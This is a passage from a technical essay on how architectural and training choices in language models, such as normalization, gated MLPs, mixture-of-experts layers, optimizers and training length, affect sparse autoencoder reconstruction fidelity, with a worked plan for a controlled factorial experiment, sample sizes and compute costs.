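| 2,048 | TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

Under the restriction, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by about half towards the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. This is hard to reconcile with Takahashi and colleagues' conclusion that the restriction does not materially degrade performance. The TopK model also needed twice the width to match an ordinary model's perplexity. A design can thus achieve perfect reconstruction by representing less, so a comparison of fidelity should also report the subject models' losses.

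### Training choices that move the same property

The last four rows of the 7B table show training changes with the architecture unchanged, and these affected the largest activation as much as the architectural changes did. Removing weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, tripled the largest activation. Doubling the number of training tokens halved it. Computing the loss only on positions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text raised it tenfold. The effects of both the architectural and the training changes therefore span well over a factor of ten.

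Suppose one model family has a total FVU of 0.0045 and another has 0.017. In the illustration, doubling the length of training can alone produce that gap, even when the architecture is the same and the autoencoders reconstruct content equally well. The gap between plain and gated MLPs is far smaller, so a moderate difference in training could easily hide or reverse it.

The effect of training length varies. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers get worse with more extensive pretraining across three image–text models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. These models also differ in other aspects of their training, so they are weaker evidence about length than Sun and colleagues' pair, but the disagreement is a reason not to extrapolate from one doubling of tokens.

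The size of an architectural effect on outliers can also depend on the checkpoint at which researchers measure it. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outlier coordinates in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens appeared early and multiplied rapidly before their share declined and levelled off. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall in a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, and links the fall to the declining learning rate. A variant with gated normalization had no early surge, and its activations stayed small throughout training.

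The optimizer also affects outlier features. Adam, the usual choice, gives each weight its own step size. SOAP sets step sizes in a rotated coordinate system, so they are not tied to individual weights. He and colleagues found that optimizers like SOAP substantially reduce outlier features, as does their Outlier Protected block. Their main result combines the two changes: when they stored the numbers of a 125-million-parameter model in 8 bits, perplexity rose from 14.71 to 14.87 with the new block and SOAP, but from 16.00 to 63.4 with Pre-LN and Adam. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the architecture and how much from the optimizer. Not every alternative to Adam helps. S2D reports large outliers with Muon, another recent optimizer, as well as with AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

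Some changes are hard to classify as architecture or training. *μnit Scaling* (2025) compares models of 1 to 13 billion parameters under a standard parametrization with models under unit scaling, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a standard size. Only the models under the standard parametrization had outliers in the inputs to their blocks. The paper does not identify the mechanism, so the result cannot be attributed to a particular component.

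### Why fewer outliers need not mean a different FVU

Kurtosis and the largest activation both depend on individual coordinates, whereas FVU depends only on squared lengths. For example, a four-dimensional activation might sometimes be (8, 0, 0, 0) and otherwise zero. Rotating the coordinate system could turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length. This halves the largest coordinate and lowers kurtosis from 4 to 1, its minimum. But all the variance still lies along one direction, and an autoencoder rotated the same way would have the same FVU.

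This matters most for the optimizer results. An optimizer whose step sizes are not tied to individual weights might spread a dominant direction over many coordinates without weakening it. Quantization would then improve, because large individual values degrade it, but PC1's share would stay at 97%. Measuring PC1's share in He and colleagues' models would show whether this happens.

FVU and the kurtosis measure used by He and colleagues also treat the mean differently. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels* reports that outlier coordinates tend to have averages far from zero but not an unusual spread. FVU subtracts the mean activation, so a large mean by itself contributes nothing to it. The kurtosis measure does not subtract the mean, though He and colleagues found that doing so made no qualitative difference to their results.

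Even measuring PC1's share directly would not determine content FVU. Delisle and Tan's results suggest two effects that could oppose each other. In Qwen 2.5 7B, standard autoencoders used many of their active features on PC1, so a design without massive activations would free features for content. In DINOv2, however, content FVU rose by 25% when massive activations disappeared. The language-model experiments above don't show which effect would be larger.

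### Mixture-of-experts layers in toy models

The evidence on mixture-of-experts layers concerns superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap can make it harder for an autoencoder to identify the active features, so activations from a design with less superposition might be easier to reconstruct.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared small networks trained to compress a list of numbers and rebuild it. Each number stands for one feature and is usually zero. With 100 features, they compared a dense network that had 20 hidden dimensions with three mixture-of-experts networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among their experts:

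| Network | Hidden dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

The dense network had the most superposition, measured as features per dimension based on the squared size of the weights. This figure fell towards 1, which means no superposition, as the number of experts grew. This is because the router sends different inputs to different experts, so a feature has to share space only with other features handled by the same expert.

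The dense network also had a lower reconstruction loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore seems to come from representing fewer features. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions in total, the dense network represented 10 features and a network with three experts represented 8.

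These results are weak evidence about autoencoder fidelity in a language model. Chaudhari and colleagues note that their networks have no attention, realistic data or realistic routing. The networks also lack a residual stream. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, all experts read from and write to the same residual stream, so features that are separate inside the experts have to share dimensions again there, which is where researchers usually attach an autoencoder. Reduced superposition might show up more clearly in an autoencoder trained on a single expert's neurons.

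### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so removing a component from an existing model is an attractive alternative. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) did this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

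The nonlinear step in LayerNorm is dividing an activation by its own standard deviation, σ(*x*). Baroni and colleagues replace σ(*x*) with a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens:

$$\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Here γ and β are LayerNorm's learned scale and offset. The remaining function is linear. Making this replacement everywhere at once ruins the model, so they made it one place at a time, starting with the inputs to the MLPs, and fine-tuned after each one.

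They also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule, but kept its LayerNorm. The losses on OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning, demonstrate the value of this control:

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
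| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067 nats, but the extra training on OpenWebText lowered it by more, so the models without LayerNorm have a lower loss than the original models at every size. A comparison of autoencoder fidelity also needs to control for the extra training, because fine-tuning may change how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

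In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's activation normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. With LayerNorm removed, it stayed between about 300 and 500, similar to other tokens. The share of attention heads with a sink on the first token changed much less, falling from 55% to 45%.

Removing LayerNorm should therefore raise total FVU sharply in GPT-2 small if it reduces the first token's influence there as it does in GPT-2 medium, because the first token supplies nearly all of PC1's dominance in the small model. Baroni and colleagues did not test autoencoders, only other interpretability methods, so neither total nor content FVU is known for these models.

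Their results for those other methods suggest that a simpler architecture is not necessarily easier to analyse in every way. Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component contributes to the final prediction. Its average error fell from 49% to zero without LayerNorm, as it must when the last step is linear. Attribution patching approximates the effect of swapping an activation from one text into another. It did not become more accurate, although researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused its errors.

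The rise in loss from splicing in an autoencoder would need particular care to interpret. Suppose an autoencoder returns activations in the right direction but 5% too short. LayerNorm cancels the error when a block takes its input directly from the stream after the splice, while a model without LayerNorm passes it on. The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The same FVU could therefore produce a different rise in loss, because removing LayerNorm changes both the activations and how later layers process them.

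Removing LayerNorm from a trained GPT-2 tests less than training without it would. GPT-2 learned its features over a full training run with LayerNorm, and 300 to 800 steps of fine-tuning probably leave most of them intact. If content FVU hardly changed after the edit, that would suggest that having LayerNorm when the model runs matters little for content. LayerNorm could still have influenced which features the model learned, and that influence would persist in the edited weights. A comparison with He and colleagues' Outlier Protected models, which never had the usual normalization, would capture that influence, but it would also capture the effects of the other parts needed to make such models trainable.

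Baroni and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that the control lacks. It penalizes differences in standard deviation between token positions, which directly discourages an unusually large first token. The first token's length also fell in their experiments without this term, so the penalty is not the sole cause. An early version of the procedure worked on GPT-2 small without the penalty. An autoencoder trained on that version and one trained on a matching control would differ only in the removal of LayerNorm and in what the model learned while adjusting to it.

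## How to design an experiment that isolates one component

The experiments that changed one component of a language model measured loss, outliers or benchmark scores, but not autoencoder fidelity. To measure Δ, a researcher would have to train matched models from scratch and then fit autoencoders to each. Most of the work in designing the experiment is deciding what to hold equal, since two different models cannot be equal in every respect at once.

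### Fixing the training regime

A convenient base model has the shape of Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, a width of 768 and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Every variant keeps this width and depth and trains on the same tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer, context length, batch size, number of steps and code.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, came close to this standard at a much larger scale. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens each to compare transformers with three recurrent designs. Models of the same size shared their data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width. Some had Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it.

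Even here, the transformers with Canon layers also differed from the plain ones in applying rotary positions to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Separating the two effects would take another set of models with Canon layers and full rotary positions.

A similar problem can arise with gated MLPs, which often use a different nonlinear function from plain ones. Using the same function, such as GELU, in both would leave the gate as the only difference.

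Models whose weight matrices differ in shape cannot start from identical weights, but they can train on the same data in the same order. Pairing models by data order removes some noise from a comparison, though perhaps not much. An earlier instalment of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially when only the initial weights changed. Each design therefore needs several seeds, even with a shared data order.

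### Matching parameters or compute

A plain MLP with *h* neurons has two matrices and 2*dh* weights, while a gated one has three matrices and 3*dh* weights. To have the same number of parameters, the gated MLP needs two-thirds as many neurons, or 2,048 instead of 3,072. This also equalizes the computation per token.

An expert layer cannot match a dense layer in both total parameters and parameters used per token, because each token uses only some of the expert layer's parameters. The table shows the options for eight experts with two active per token. It leaves out the embeddings and the router, which adds only about 6,000 weights per layer.

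| Design | Neurons per MLP or expert | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, plain | 3,072 | 85 million | 85 million |
| Dense, gated | 2,048 | 85 million | 85 million |
| Experts, plain, equal active parameters | 1,536 | 85 million | 255 million |
| Experts, gated, equal active parameters | 1,024 | 85 million | 255 million |
| Experts, plain, equal total parameters | 384 | 42 million | 85 million |

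Matching active parameters shows how experts affect fidelity at a fixed amount of computation per token, but it gives the expert model three times as many total parameters to store what it learns. Matching total parameters removes that advantage but halves the computation per token. Matching active parameters is the better choice for the main experiment, because developers use experts to gain capacity without adding computation. A few models matched on total parameters would show how much of any effect comes from the extra capacity.

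Matching compute per token is enough when the models share a tokenizer, but it gets more complicated when the tokenizer changes too. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compares a model that reads characters with one that reads ordinary tokens, and matches their average compute per document, including attention.

### Tuning the learning rate for each design

A shared learning rate can handicap one of the designs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Many new optimizers had seemed impressive partly because researchers compared them with that untuned recipe.

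For small models, *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) recommends trying three to five learning rates spaced at roughly equal ratios and training a model to completion at each one. For large models, it recommends tuning the learning rate on a narrow model under μP, a parametrization that makes the best rate nearly independent of width.

The best result in a learning-rate sweep is partly due to luck, so the final comparison should use new runs. For example, in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the team trained three models of each architecture at each of four learning rates and chose the rate with the lowest average validation error for each architecture. They then retrained the models from scratch on newly generated data.

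Experimenters should choose the learning rate by the subject model's validation loss, never by autoencoder fidelity. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter design, using a quarter of the learning rate cut the largest activation by more than half, so an experimenter who chose the rate by total FVU could produce a wide range of results. Training autoencoders on the models from the learning-rate sweep would show how much the choice of rate matters. If one design has lower content FVU at every reasonable rate, the conclusion does not depend on the tuning.

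Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating seeds, because one 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. The worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them in all four settings, which is good evidence of a consistent benefit. But this approach mixes the effects of learning rate and chance, so its results can't be used to estimate the seed variance needed to calculate a sample size.

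### Equal tokens and equal loss

Comparing models after the same number of training tokens measures Δ, the total effect of the component, including any effect it has by improving prediction.

Comparing models at equal loss shows whether two models that predict equally well still differ in fidelity. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) defends this kind of comparison for benchmark scores. If two architectures train on the same corpus and reach the same loss, a remaining difference in ability probably reflects inductive bias, an architecture's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.

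Suppose that, after training on the same number of tokens, a gated model has a loss of 3.00 and a content FVU of 0.160, while a plain model has a loss of 3.05 and a content FVU of 0.150. The researcher then trains another gated model on fewer tokens, and it reaches a loss of 3.05 with a content FVU of 0.152. The FVU gap has shrunk from 0.010 to 0.002, so most of it was associated with the gated model's lower loss. However, the two models with equal loss trained on different numbers of tokens. If training length itself affects fidelity, the remaining 0.002 includes that effect.

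Equal loss is especially useful for splice cost, because a model that predicts poorly has less to lose from a bad reconstruction.

A more informative version trains each design for several different lengths and plots fidelity against loss. If changing a component leaves models on the same curve, the change has no effect on fidelity beyond its effect on loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used this method to compare losses on different texts, with more than 6,000 checkpoints. Replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba's barely moved the curves, while changing the training data moved them a lot. It is unknown whether fidelity curves would behave the same way, since two models can make similar predictions from very different activations.

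Taking the models of equal loss from checkpoints partway through the main runs can reverse a result. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers may switch rank while the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Training a separate run for each length, with its own complete learning-rate schedule, avoids this problem. An alternative that takes less compute is to resume from a checkpoint and lower the learning rate over a short final stretch.

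### Fixing the measurement

All models in the base design have 12 layers, so autoencoders on the residual stream after layers 3, 6 and 9 sit at the same relative depth in each model. Measuring at three depths would show whether a component only shifts a pattern earlier or later in the network.

The researcher should run all models on the same held-out passages, at the same length and with the same start-token convention, and compute FVU both over all tokens and over ordinary tokens only, excluding those with extreme norms. Excluding extreme tokens can reduce the influence of massive activations but doesn't always remove it. For example, on ordinary tokens, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B had a total FVU of 0.014 and a content FVU of 0.278, so the first principal component still held about 95% of the variance. If an autoencoder's training excludes extreme tokens, as Qwen Scope's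 did, its main score has to exclude them too.

TopK autoencoders suit this comparison because the researcher can set L0 exactly. When Delisle and Tan tuned a sparsity penalty to reach an L0 of 64, they got values from about 47 to 74. Training TopK autoencoders with 16, 32, 64 and 128 active features, at dictionary sizes of 6,144 and 24,576, would give one fidelity curve per dictionary size at each layer.

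The autoencoders also need tuning for each subject model. Otherwise, a design that produces smaller activations could look worse only because the autoencoder's learning rate suits larger ones. Dividing each model's activations by a single constant, chosen so that the activations have the same average squared length across models, removes most of this problem without changing FVU. A short sweep of learning rates, with the same number of candidates for every design, should deal with the rest.

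Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which their autoencoders converged fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large should start at half the rate. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited computing budget. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features could die. Their remedies were to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining error. Researchers should apply both remedies to every model and report the share of dead features, because a high share may reflect a training problem rather than a flaw in the design.

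Total FVU, content FVU and splice cost are most useful together. If total FVU changes but content FVU does not, the component has probably changed massive activations and left ordinary content about as easy to reconstruct as before. A change in content FVU suggests that the content itself has become easier or harder to reconstruct. A change in splice cost alone suggests that later layers tolerate errors better or worse, or that the errors fall in different directions.

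Three layers, four L0 values, two dictionary sizes and three scores make 72 comparisons for each component. If the component had no effect, three or four of them would still appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researcher should therefore choose one main outcome in advance, such as content FVU at layer 6 with 64 active features and the larger dictionary.

### A factorial example

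A factorial experiment varies several components at once and trains models with every combination. The example here has three architectural factors and one training factor:

| Factor | Lower level (−½) | Upper level (+½) |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, normalization | RMSNorm before each block | RMSNorm before and after each block |
| *G*, MLP type | Plain | Gated, with two-thirds as many neurons |
| *E*, experts | Dense | Eight experts, two active |
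| *T*, training length | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |

The four factors have 16 combinations, or cells. For a dense model with 160 million parameters, including embeddings, the two training lengths are 3.2 and 32 billion tokens. The expert models train on the same numbers of tokens, even though they have more parameters in total. Their training loss usually includes an extra term that pushes the router to use all the experts. That term counts as part of the component, since the experts may not train well without it.

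Let *F* be the fidelity measured in cell *c* with model seed *r* and autoencoder seed *s*. The statistical model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_{crs} = \mu &+ \beta_N N + \beta_G G + \beta_E E + \beta_T T\\
&+ \beta_{NG}NG + \beta_{NE}NE + \beta_{GE}GE\\
&+ \beta_{NT}NT + \beta_{GT}GT + \beta_{ET}ET\\
&+ \text{higher-order terms} + u_{cr} + e_{crs}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line contains the overall mean and the main effects. Because the levels are coded as −½ and +½, each main effect is the average difference between a factor's two levels. The second line contains interactions between architectural components, and the third contains interactions between architecture and training length. The seed terms *u* and *e* have variances σ²ᵤ and σ²ₑ. All autoencoders on one subject model share the same *u*, so the analysis should average their results and count each subject model once.

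The model can separate these effects because every combination occurs equally often, unlike among released families, where the properties come bundled together.

### When architecture and training length interact

Suppose the experiment gives these average content FVUs, which are invented:

| | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 0.140 | 0.160 | +0.020 |
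| Gated MLP | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Effect of gating | +0.020 | 0 | |

The main effect of gating is +0.010, the average of its effects at the two lengths (0.020 and 0), although its effect is not 0.010 at either length. The interaction β_GT is the difference between the two effects, 0 − 0.020 = −0.020.

One possible explanation is that gating only speeds up training, so the gated model reaches the same state as the plain model, but earlier. The equal-loss comparison could test this explanation. If it is right, the gap at 20 tokens per parameter should disappear in that comparison. Alternatively, the two designs may represent content differently early in training and become more alike later.

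An interaction would also limit what anyone could learn from released models. If a plain model trained briefly scored 0.140 and a gated model trained for a long time scored 0.160, subtracting the average effect of longer training, 0.010, would leave 0.010 for gating. But in this example the true effect of gating is 0.020 at the short length and 0 at the long one, so even a researcher who knew both main effects exactly would get the wrong answer at either length.

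Some interactions result only from the scale of measurement. If FVU without gating is 0.10 after short training and 0.20 after long training, and gating raises it by 10% in both cases, the effects are 0.010 and 0.020. That interaction disappears if the analysis uses the logarithm of FVU, because the two effects are then equal.

### How many models to train

For a comparison of two groups, or arms, the number of subject models in each is approximately

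$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between models of the same design. With a 5% significance threshold and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ), the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

To detect a content FVU difference of 0.01 when σ is 0.005,

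$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.005^2}{0.01^2} \approx 3.9,$$

so each arm needs 4 models. If σ is 0.01, it needs 16. The formula treats σ as known. A *t*-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, raises these numbers to about 6 and 17.

The relevant variance combines both kinds of seed. With *m* autoencoders per subject model,

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}.$$

For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found autoencoder noise (σₑ) of only 0.0003. If σᵤ is 0.005, this noise adds less than 0.4% to the variance, so extra autoencoder seeds would be wasted effort. For Qwen 2.5 7B, σₑ is 0.0084. With the same σᵤ, the experiment would need about 15 models instead of 4 if each had one autoencoder, or 7 if each had four. PC1 bypass would bring the number of models back to 4. A pilot should therefore measure autoencoder noise in each design.

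The important unknown is σᵤ, which evidence from speech models suggests could be much larger than the autoencoder's noise. *GSLM2* (2026) covers systems in which an encoder learns to represent audio and a language model then trains on the encoder's output. The team trained eight encoders with different seeds and estimated how much of the variation in final scores came from each stage. The encoder accounted for about 67% to 98% of it, depending on the score. A subject model resembles the encoder in that everything in the second stage depends on it, but the figures may not carry over to FVU.

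Researchers could estimate σᵤ for one design by fitting autoencoders to the ten Pythia-160M runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). The runs use different seeds, which change both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. An estimate from only ten models would be imprecise. If their standard deviation were 0.005, the 95% confidence interval for σᵤ would run from 0.0034 to 0.0091, and the required number of models per arm would range from 2 to about 13.

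The pilot would also show how to handle failed runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten seeds at 410 million parameters, both with sudden spikes in training loss and poor final accuracy. The researcher should set a rule in advance for excluding such runs, based on the loss rather than FVU. If one design fails more often than another, the report should include results with and without the failures, because the component may be causing the instability.

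In the factorial experiment, every model contributes to the estimate of every factor's effect. Two models in each of the 16 cells makes 32 models, with 16 at each level of each factor, which is enough to detect a main effect of 0.01 when σ is 0.01. Three separate two-arm experiments with the same precision would need 96 models.

Interactions require more models. With *r* models per cell, the variances of the two kinds of estimate are

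$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_G) = \frac{\sigma^2}{4r}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{GT}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{r}.$$

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many models as detecting a main effect of the same size. Detecting an interaction of 0.01 takes 128 models if σ is 0.01, or 32 if σ is 0.005.

### What it would cost

A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND* operations for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. For a model with 160 million parameters,

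$$6 \times (1.6\times10^8) \times (3.2\times10^9) \approx 3.1\times10^{18}$$

operations cover 20 tokens per parameter, and ten times as many cover 200.

Allen-Zhu reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU-hours on H200s. The same formula gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. The table uses this rate and a price of roughly $2.50 per GPU-hour.

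| Stage | Runs | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate sweep: 8 designs, 2 lengths, 4 rates | 64 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 900 | $2,250 |
| Main experiment, 2 seeds per cell | 32 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 450 | $1,130 |
| Main experiment, 8 seeds per cell | 128 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1,800 | $4,500 |

Small models generally use GPUs less efficiently than large ones, and mixture-of-experts models also spend time on routing, so the actual cost could be several times higher. Even at three times these estimates, the sweep and the 32 main runs would cost about $10,000 in total.

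The sweep takes twice as much compute as the smaller main experiment, even with one seed per rate. Tuning at the short length and checking only the two best rates at the long one would nearly halve the compute for the sweep.

Training the autoencoders adds little computation. Each subject model needs 24 of them, one for each combination of three layers, four L0 values and two dictionary sizes. Training all 24 on 100 million tokens each takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per subject model, or 2% of the computation for the 32 main runs. Tuning the autoencoders would multiply this by a small factor.

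### Cheaper substitutes

A researcher studying one component could use existing Pythia models as the control. van der Wal and colleagues also released the tokenized and shuffled data for each of their seeds, so ten modified models could train on the same batches as the ten existing 160M models. With ten models in each group, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 1.25σ, or 0.006 if σ is 0.005.

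This plan halves the number of runs but has two drawbacks. Training on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia did, takes about 240 GPU-hours per run and limits the result to heavily overtrained models. Pythia's learning rate is also fixed, so tuning the rate only for the modified design would favour that design. Using Pythia's rate for both would be fairer if a small sweep showed that the modified design trains well at that rate.

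Comparing two released models of equal width takes very few resources. The comparison can't isolate a component, but it can help in planning a controlled experiment. For example, if content FVU differs between two families only in late layers, the experiment should include those layers.

Saved checkpoints with equal loss are also cheap, but they usually differ in training length and in the stage of the learning-rate schedule.

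A regression over many released models is the most ambitious substitute for a controlled experiment. It could include dozens of families and find properties that tend to go with high or low fidelity, but it could not separate the effects of properties that always occur together.

Unrecorded differences between models can also distort the comparison. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared released models with their own to study the effect of the tokenizer, some of the released models fell on noticeably different curves. They suspected the cause was tied embeddings, which their own models lacked. In a regression without a variable for tied embeddings, the difference could have appeared as an effect of the tokenizer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reduced this risk by varying one factor at a time among models matched on the others. This is safer than fitting all factors at once but leaves far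 fewer usable models.

### Would results from small models hold for large ones?

An effect measured at 160 million parameters might shrink, grow or reverse at 8 billion. In optimizer research, for example, Wen and colleagues found that the best alternatives to AdamW trained 100-million-parameter models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but 1.2-billion-parameter models only 1.1 times as fast.

Small models may also vary more between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of models trained from different seeds diverge. The predictions first became more alike and then diverged. In larger models they converged again later in training, but in the smallest they never did. If activations behave similarly, σᵤ could be larger in small models, and some of what an autoencoder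 has to reconstruct in them could be specific to one training run.

Other evidence supports using small experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how well seven kinds of linguistic information could be read from Pythia's activations during training. The trajectories correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. This shows that one design develops similarly at different sizes, which makes it more plausible that results from small models transfer to larger ones, but it doesn't show that the difference between two designs stays constant across sizes.

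Allen-Zhu's results bear more directly on differences between architectures. In his earlier work with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of natural text, most architectural differences were too small to see in benchmark scores. They became measurable at one to two trillion tokens, although the newer runs also used better data. Yet results on synthetic tasks had predicted many of these differences with models under 100 million parameters. Canon layers reduced the training tokens needed by about 30% at 8 billion parameters, and this reduction showed no sign of shrinking with scale.

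A small experiment can be informative if its measurement is sensitive enough. Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure for small models because many of their answers are close to guesses. FVU doesn't have this weakness, since it is a continuous error averaged over many thousands of tokens. We don't yet know whether the size of an effect on FVU changes with model scale, and the best way to find out is to measure the effect at several model sizes.

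Repeating the comparison at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would show a trend, and a pair of models at 1.4 billion could test whether it continues. At 20 tokens per parameter, that pair would take about 400 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 32 small models. One version of the analysis should increase the number of active features with width and another should keep it fixed, because this choice strongly affects how fidelity changes with size. If the effect keeps its sign and roughly its size across the 20-fold range of parameters, extrapolating it to an 8-billion-parameter model is reasonable. If it shrinks steadily, as the optimizers' advantage did, the small-model result would be weak evidence about Llama or Gemma.
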